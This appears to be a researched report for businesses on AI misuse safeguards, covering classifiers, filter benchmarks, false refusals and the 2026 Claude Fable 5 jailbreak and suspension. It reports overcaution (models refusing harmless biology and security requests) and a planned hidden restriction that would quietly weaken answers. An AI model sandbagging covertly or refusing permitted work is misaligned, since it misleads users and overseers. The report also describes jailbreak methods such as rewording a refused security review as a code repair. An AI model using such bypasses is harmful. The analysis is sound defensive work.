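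Training a probe is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, and an exchange that ends harmfully may begin with an innocent question. If the probe had to give every token in a harmful exchange a high score, it would learn to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't cause an exchange to be flagged.

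The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, another reason not to let it refuse requests alone. When the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines their scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. A business that buys access to a closed model can't build its own probe because it can't see the model's internal activity.

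| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt old system | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the old system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

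Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over about 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability is too little data to show that the final system is safer than the two before it. There is better evidence for checking whole exchanges in general, since the three systems that do so had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old system's rate.

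Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues call 0.38% a refusal rate, while the original paper reports it as the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers. The two systems also covered different subjects and processed different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the old system refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that is about 32%. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one, so its main advantage is that it costs less to run.

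Skilled attackers have since got past these defences. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that automated testing produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies confirmed the findings and added specific protections. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that attackers could still evade Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI notes that its own method took months to develop and that Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers. It recommends that providers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that examines each exchange separately can't detect a long series of failed attempts.

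### Filters that deployers can buy or run

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers around its own models but doesn't offer them as a separate product. A deployer that wants its own filter can use a service such as OpenAI's Moderation API or Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. *ExpGuard* (2026) explains that OpenAI's service sorts text into predefined categories such as hate and violence, and that Microsoft's also rates the content's severity. A deployer can instead run an open classifier on its own computers, or ask a general-purpose model whether each message is harmful.

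Independent tests have found large differences between these options. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested five commercial filters and concluded that none was good enough for high-stakes use. General-purpose models given a very simple prompt consistently did better. A larger follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The table shows some of the results.

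| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Ordinary harmless requests flagged | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 52.9% | 1.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
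| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 0.0% | 60.5% | 7.8% |

The first four are specialised filters, and the last three are general-purpose models that Waibl and colleagues prompted to act as filters. The best specialised filters had caught up with the best general models on plain requests, but the general models were better overall on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged about four in five harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues conclude that specialised filters tend to react more to the form of an attack than to what the person wants.

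That may be acceptable to a shop whose customers rarely write that way. Lakera Guard's 20.3% false-alarm rate on ordinary requests is a bigger problem, because it would flag about 200 of every 1,000 honest messages.

Waibl and colleagues used only 300 ordinary harmless requests, so a filter that scored 0.0% could still wrongly flag up to about 1.3% of such requests, which is 26 times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on its own traffic. The detection rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's either, because Waibl and colleagues used clearly harmful requests and fixed jailbreaks, and didn't test long conversations or attackers who adapt to the filter.

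A model can be much better at recognising harmful answers than harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6% of the harmful requests but 92.1% of the harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation service caught a slightly lower share of answers than of requests. A deployer therefore needs to know how well a filter performs on the text it will check, whether that is requests or answers.

Filters for indirect prompt injection are a separate choice. PIGuard, a small classifier that companies can run themselves, caught 92.1% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because their instructions covered harmful content but didn't mention injections. For a shop whose assistant reads customers' emails and product reviews, PIGuard may still be more useful than a filter that scores high on weapons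 questions.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) found that filters under attack held up better on the most severe categories of harm than on milder ones. They also missed harmful content more often than they wrongly flagged safe content. A low false-alarm rate may therefore mean only that a filter rarely flags anything. Google's ShieldGemma 2B, for instance, flagged none of the harmless requests in the test by Waibl and colleagues but caught only 18.3% of the harmful ones.

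Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor for a small business. At the prices Waibl and colleagues recorded, checking 10,000 short requests with GPT-5.2 would cost about $5. The delay may matter more, because GPT-5.2 took about a second per request and Qwen3Guard about a fifth of a second. A shop that waits for separate checks on the message and the reply adds this delay twice.

### Why these filters don't enforce a refund policy

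Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, tested filters on rules of the kind that companies write, such as giving no discounts or authorising returns only for orders from the last 60 days. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of a filter's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of violations that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

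Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 84.2% on a standard test of harmful content but only 13.1% on company rules, even when given the rules as a custom category. The researchers' own filter, trained partly on thousands of invented company policies, scored 73.1%. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 27% of violations, and about 27% of its alarms would be false. That is a large improvement, but a shop couldn't rely on it alone to protect a refund tool.

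Hoover and colleagues also trained the same small model on different material. It initially scored 26.7% on company rules. Training on safety examples raised the score to only 33.3%, while training on company policies raised it to 75.4%. This is direct evidence that learning to recognise dangerous content does little to help a filter spot breaches of company policy.

Giving an existing filter the shop's returns policy may not be enough either. *SingGuard* (2026) points out that a filter may keep applying the categories it learned in training even when its prompt contains a new policy. To counter this, the researchers trained their filter on the same content under different rules, so that the correct answer changed with the policy. A deployer can check for this problem by giving the filter the same refund request, for a 41-day-old order, under a 30-day policy and a 60-day policy. If the result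 is the same under both, the filter isn't applying the policy.

A shop can enforce some rules by checking the assistant's actions instead of its words. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns a simulated retailer's policy into formal conditions on tool calls. Before a return goes through, for example, the order must have been delivered, and the customer must have logged in, own the order and have confirmed the return. The kitchenware shop could add its 30-day limit as another condition. The refund tool would then reject a request on day 41 even if the customer had persuaded the assistant to approve it.

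## What does stronger resistance cost legitimate users?

Stronger safeguards hurt legitimate users mainly by refusing harmless requests. The best classifiers now wrongly block far fewer than one in a hundred ordinary requests, but the errors cluster in subjects such as biology and computer security, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first turned away nearly all requests. Deployers also have to write software that handles refusals, and some must let the provider keep records of their conversations for a month.

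### Measuring false refusals

The usual measure is

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests.

The measured rate of refusals depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester chooses. A random sample of customer messages to a shop would mostly be questions about deliveries, which hardly any model refuses. Researchers therefore collect requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, an early benchmark, contains such requests, and the later OR-Bench has a larger set.

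Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) point out in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* that these benchmarks score each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a model answers one wording of a question and refuses another that means the same. To test this, they took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five rewordings of each. After filtering, they sent more than 10,000 prompts to nine models.

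The false refusal rate ranged from 1.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Meta's Llama 2 13B. Every model except two versions of Llama 2, which dates from 2023, had a rate of about 8% or less.

The researchers then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They computed a "confusion" score from differences in word meaning, the model's predictions and how predictable the text was to the model. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for severe confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The score is hard to interpret because it rises when the model processes the two prompts more differently, yet refusing only one of two prompts is arguably more inconsistent when they are nearly identical. Still, the comparison shows that a false refusal rate leaves out a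 good deal about how a model refuses.

None of these rates predicts what an ordinary business would see. The test includes only rewordings that three moderation models gave a middling risk score, so the material is borderline and some of it may deserve a refusal. The researchers also detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "can't" and "sorry", so they could have counted a helpful answer that begins with an apology as a refusal.

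Anonto and colleagues argue that false refusals can eventually make products less safe, because frustrated developers loosen the safeguards.

### Must a safer model be less helpful?

A provider that simply makes its model refuse more readily will also turn away more users with legitimate requests. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this trade-off inside 12 small open models.

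Researchers can treat the numbers that each layer of a model produces as a point in space. In each layer, Zhang and colleagues found one direction, vₐ, that separates the requests a model answers from those it refuses, and another, v_b, that separates harmless requests from harmful ones. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests seemed to have little effect on whether they answered.

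Earlier methods strengthened or weakened the first direction, which made a model more or less willing to answer everything. Zhang and colleagues instead changed a layer's weights, W, by an amount Δ chosen so that, for any input x,

x(W + Δ)vₐ = (σₐ / σ_b) × xWv_b.

The left side is the changed layer's signal to answer. The right side is the original layer's signal that the request is harmless, put on the same scale using the ratio of standard deviations, σₐ / σ_b. After the change, signs that a request is harmless push the model towards answering it, and signs of harm push it towards refusing.

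This method's F1 score, a combined measure of how well a model avoids both jailbreaks and false refusals, was 11.45% higher than that of the best earlier method. The models kept 95.92% of their performance on other tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues selected requests that the original models had handled wrongly, so the result shows that the method can correct known mistakes but doesn't measure how often the models would err in normal use. The right angles also don't prove that the two decisions are independent. Two signals can have different directions and still rise and fall together, as they must to some extent in any model that refuses most openly harmful requests.

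OpenAI's experiments with safe completions showed that training can improve both safety and helpfulness in larger models too. But Anonto and colleagues cite research by Mai and others that found stronger jailbreak defences could reduce accuracy and helpfulness.

Better training also can't teach a classifier to distinguish between two people who send the same request for different reasons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A drug developer and a poisoner might ask the same question about that work, and a classifier that receives only the question has to block both or neither. To treat them differently, the provider needs to know who is asking.

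### How small error rates add up

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate classifier blocks more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose a product receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its classifier catches 95% of the attacks. The table shows the results at false refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, the figures Anthropic gave for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers.

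| False refusal rate | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

Even at the lower rate, about five out of six blocked requests are legitimate, so a shop that banned every customer whose message set off the classifier would ban mostly honest ones. Whether stopping 95 attacks justifies 500 false refusals depends on what the attacks could do. A provider might gladly accept that many false refusals to prevent help with a biological weapon, but a shop wouldn't accept them just to stop its assistant from writing rude limericks.

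False blocks are more disruptive in products that call the model many times for a single task. A coding agent, for example, might make 200 calls while it repairs a program. If each call has an independent 0.05% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.38% of calls, a task that makes 200 calls has about a 53% chance of being interrupted at least once, assuming the errors are independent. To keep that chance below 1%, the classifier could wrongly block only about one call in 20,000.

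Real calls aren't independent, because an agent usually sends much of the same material each time. If a file in the project sets off the classifier once, it will probably do so again on the next call. False blocks at the same average rate would therefore interrupt fewer tasks, but retrying would be less likely to help.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards against misuse. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the app notified the user.

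Many of the false refusals were deliberate. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones, a band it calls the safety margin. In biology, the company blocked almost everything at launch, which restricted biologists but let other users have the model sooner. Anthropic explains that refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

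Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This figure counts whole sessions, and the classifier was right in some of the sessions with a fallback, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate. If a typical session contained 20 independent requests, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean that the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took the figure to mean a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and said that legitimate security prompts had set off the safeguards significantly more often in testing. The complaint about security prompts could still be accurate, because a user who works only on software flaws would see far more fallbacks than the average user.

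Some early fallbacks were mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one the day after launch, though it soon received a normal answer.

Independent testers measured how unevenly the cost fell. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) collects their results. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Vals AI, another testing company, scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

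| Vals AI test | With fallback answers | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5's overall index barely changed, but its science ranking fell from second to 94th. The safeguards would have been obvious right away to a company selling a study aid to chemistry students, while a company using the model to draft contracts might never have noticed them.

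An answer from a fallback model is better than none, but it may be worse than the original model's. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap, but Opus 4.8 also scored lower when tested by itself, at 15.8%.

### The safeguards that users couldn't see

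Anthropic also restricted help with developing frontier language models, and at first it planned not to tell users when the restriction applied. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the passage from the system card, the document in which a provider describes a model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would keep answering, but the safeguards would make its answers less effective. They could alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or make a small change to its weights.

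Ready, who runs a small travel app and trained some of its components himself, reports that Anthropic said a hidden restriction in Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of developers. He objected that ordinary software companies increasingly do work that only AI laboratories used to do. If Fable 5 gave him bad advice about one of his components, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or the restriction had taken effect.

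Hiding refusals presumably helps somewhat as a defence, because a competitor that sees a refusal learns what to rephrase. But to an honest customer, a hidden refusal looks like poor work by the model. She could have worked around a visible refusal or reported it as an error. Instead, she may spend days searching for a fault in her own code, and Anthropic loses the reports it would need to correct the classifier.

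According to Understanding AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Late on the day after the launch, Anthropic backed down and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by Willison. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

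### What later updates changed

Fable 5 was unavailable for part of June and returned in July with an additional classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. After asking experts for comments, it retrained the classifier on rules that describe harmless uses in detail. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

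Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, describes the 85% as a drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the original figure covered all biology fallbacks, including those of professional researchers. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be the same for a hospital patient as for a virologist.

The announcement also says that the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change: Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, but not to write programs that exploit them, so it answers some requests that Anthropic used to block on purpose. This helps users as much as a more accurate classifier would, but it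 isn't evidence that the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders.

Fable 5.1 was also better at hacking, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that the safeguards caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A deployer that moves to a stronger model may therefore get more refusals along with better answers.

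The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that it keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out what happens to a flagged request:

| Subject of the request | Result | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
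| Offensive cybersecurity | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | May fall back to Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier language model development | May fall back to Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked with no fallback | Yes |

Anthropic charges for some refusals to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It says it chose the categories with the fewest false positives, but an honest customer whose request is mistakenly placed in one of them still pays for the refusal.

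The company still tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. Deployers can't calculate the new share of affected sessions from the published reductions without knowing how many of the original fallbacks came from each subject, so they are better off counting fallbacks in their own traffic.

Professionals in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to a verification programme for their field to get access to Mythos with looser safeguards in that field. Verification gives Anthropic information about the user that a classifier can't get from the text. Verification also takes time, and when Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic could offer it only to a set of American organisations.

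### Handling refusals in an application

Businesses that use a model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, must handle refusals in their own software. The details here are Anthropic's and apply to Fable and several of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier's refusal arrives as a successful response, with HTTP status code 200 and "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. It usually names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". Software that checks only for errors will treat the refusal as an answer and may show the customer an empty message. Another Anthropic page adds that some invalid requests return error code 400, and that the model can also decline in ordinary text. A business that counts only the coded refusals will miss the ones written in text.

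When a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. Keeping it can be unsafe, since an answer about a descaler might explain how to apply it but break off before the warning about bleach. Actions that an agent has already completed may be impossible to undo. If an agent issues a refund and a classifier blocks its next step, software that restarts the whole task could pay the customer twice, so the application needs to record what the agent has already done.

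Claude's apps switch to another model automatically unless the user turns this off, but API customers have to set it up. The simplest option is to let Anthropic pick the replacement for each category of refusal, but a deployer can instead name up to three models that it has tested. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch. If the replacement is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal, so a business with heavy traffic needs enough capacity on both models.

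The response includes the name of the model that answered, but a product that ignores it changes models without anyone noticing. The name is easy to miss because, when a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the opening message has already given the original model's name and the correct one comes later. After a fallback, the API may also send further requests in that conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Those responses lack the usual marker for a switch because no model refused on that turn.

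For the kitchenware shop, this means that a model it hasn't tested may handle a return. A customer asks whether her descaler gives off toxic gas, a classifier flags the question, and a different model answers it. When she then asks for a refund on day 41, the replacement model handles that request too. The shop should also test its returns policy on the replacement and log which model answered each message.

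Some refusals are triggered by text the customer didn't write. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so an article about malware could block an innocent request to summarise the day's news. Someone could perhaps exploit this by planting alarming text in a product review to make the safeguard disable the assistant. The deployer's system prompt can also cause refusals. If it tells the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it may trigger the rule against extracting that reasoning. Anthropic advises changing the prompt in this case, because no replacement model will accept the request.

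### Keeping conversations to detect misuse

Classifiers that check each exchange separately can miss a hacking campaign spread over many requests and accounts. To detect one, a provider has to keep conversations for a while and compare them.

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required all inputs to and outputs from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. The change affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which a provider doesn't store their conversations.

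By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires the company to keep it. It doesn't train models on the data but does use it to find and reduce false positives, so the loss of privacy may lead to fewer refusals for honest users.

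These limits weren't enough for some organisations. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because it would have had to let Anthropic store its secret questions. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain documents. Letting another company store their data can also mean notifying customers and rewriting contracts.

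Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's answer, which it designed with more than 100 businesses. A customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen passwords. The systems send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

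This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch an intruder using its account, because the bank has good reason to act on a warning. It would work less well against a customer that was itself the attacker, because that customer would receive the warnings.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn of 2026 and let eligible customers use Fable without retention until the system was ready. Other organisations with zero-retention agreements still have to accept 30 days of retention or choose a less capable model. If the kitchenware shop has no such agreement, it doesn't need to change anything.

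## How can a reported jailbreak take a product offline?

A jailbreak can make a product unavailable even if nobody has used it to cause harm, because a government or provider may withdraw the model the product runs on. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted that model and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for all customers worldwide, and Fable 5 was unavailable until July 1.

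### From the report to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, two days after Fable 5 became available, Amazon contacted the Trump administration about its researchers' findings. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and why it tested the model remains unclear. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

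Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

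The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes export controls on AI models and on access to them as unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking users abroad. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

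Deployers would have faced the same difficulty. Forrester's *Total Recall* suggests that Anthropic could have avoided a full shutdown only by proving that it and its customers could keep out people who weren't US citizens. On that reading, the kitchenware shop would have had to verify the nationality of everyone who used its assistant.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the letter, in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and relied on a 2018 law that, according to one expert, the department had never used in this way. Anthropic complied, although other experts questioned Lutnick's authority because customers use these models remotely and the export regulations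 don't cover remote access.

Testing the model with the government beforehand did not protect Anthropic from this. The company says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew the launch date and didn't object.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes them as organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 came back the next day on Anthropic's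 own services. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, so businesses that bought it there may have waited longer.

### What business customers lost

The suspension reached products that other companies had built, including GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot on June 9, in code editors, on its website and in its phone apps. It removed the model from all of them on June 12 and apologised for the disruption. Copilot kept working because it also offered Claude Opus 4.8 and other models that the order didn't cover. Business customers had Fable 5 only if an administrator turned it on during those three days.

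Other developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to GPT-5.5 or an older Opus model, which The Next Web calls a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. Security teams lost Mythos, which was harder to replace. Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, and many companies were using it to find flaws in their software and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the suspension left companies less time to prepare before attackers gained similar tools (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). In Britain, the member of parliament Alistair Carns said that companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it, according to CXM (2026).

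These accounts describe interrupted trials more than failed products. Forrester thought substantial harm to businesses was unlikely because most had not yet built the model into anything important. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) also attributes the limited impact to the model having been on the market for only three days. Neither firm gives a figure for customers' losses.

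The same suspension a year into a model's life could do far more damage. A product that depended entirely on Fable 5 would have been down for about 18 days, which reduces its availability for the year to

1 − 18/365 ≈ 95.1%.

A 99.9% availability guarantee allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, so 18 days offline would use up 49 years' allowance.

Both firms advise businesses to have tested backup models ready. Gartner also warns against relying on Anthropic's automatic fallback, since the replacement model may use tools or handle unsafe requests differently. Gartner recommends sorting work by risk, pausing anything that can't tolerate such changes, and accepting that people may have to take over some tasks. In the kitchenware shop, another model could answer delivery questions while staff handled refunds.

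### The dispute over severity

Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She describes the experiment in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand in several steps.

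Moussouris denies that this bypassed a safeguard, because defenders find, fix and test flaws in this way every day. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so attackers could use the same process to locate weaknesses, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*. By Xu and colleagues' definition, the technique was a jailbreak if rewording the request got the model to provide what it had refused, and to a large extent it did. Moussouris's stronger point is that Fable 5 shouldn't have refused the first request either.

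Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past its safeguards but said that they had reached only the safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests. It repeated the work with other models and reported on June 30 that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

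This is good evidence that an attacker gained little from the results in Amazon's paper, but it doesn't show what the technique would have achieved on harder code. Some of the test code contained flaws that were already public, whereas Mythos stands out for finding obscure flaws and combining several into one attack. To learn whether the rewording gave access to that ability, someone would have to try it on code whose flaws weaker models can't find.

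Anthropic's description of the technique as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" also fits the exploit code poorly. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block. It classed fixing known flaws as "benign use" but exploit development as "high-risk dual use". The single exploit was easy to produce, but Anthropic intended to prevent that kind of work.

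The government described the bypass as much more serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the jailbreak affected the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He rejected the idea that a way to operate a cyberweapon could be minor. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials went further and said the workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities. Moussouris's description of the paper doesn't support that claim, and Kahn concludes that the technique didn't unlock Mythos's most powerful capabilities.

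In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to. He also said such evaluations are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler's and Anthropic's statements are compatible, since a strong safeguard may still leave too much risk if the model behind it is dangerous enough.

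Anthropic and the government disagreed largely because they assessed different things. Anthropic measured what the bypass had produced and compared it with what people could already get elsewhere. The government was more concerned with the abilities the safeguard restricted. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws hardly matters. Anthropic replied that every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases.

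Outsiders had little way to check either side's claims. Moussouris believed she was the only independent expert who had read Amazon's paper. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but she acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't seen the paper. The letter is therefore evidence of how much defenders value these models, not of how severe the jailbreak was.

Anthropic's response to the report may have mattered as much as the report itself. Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have come if Anthropic had started work on a fix or paused access.

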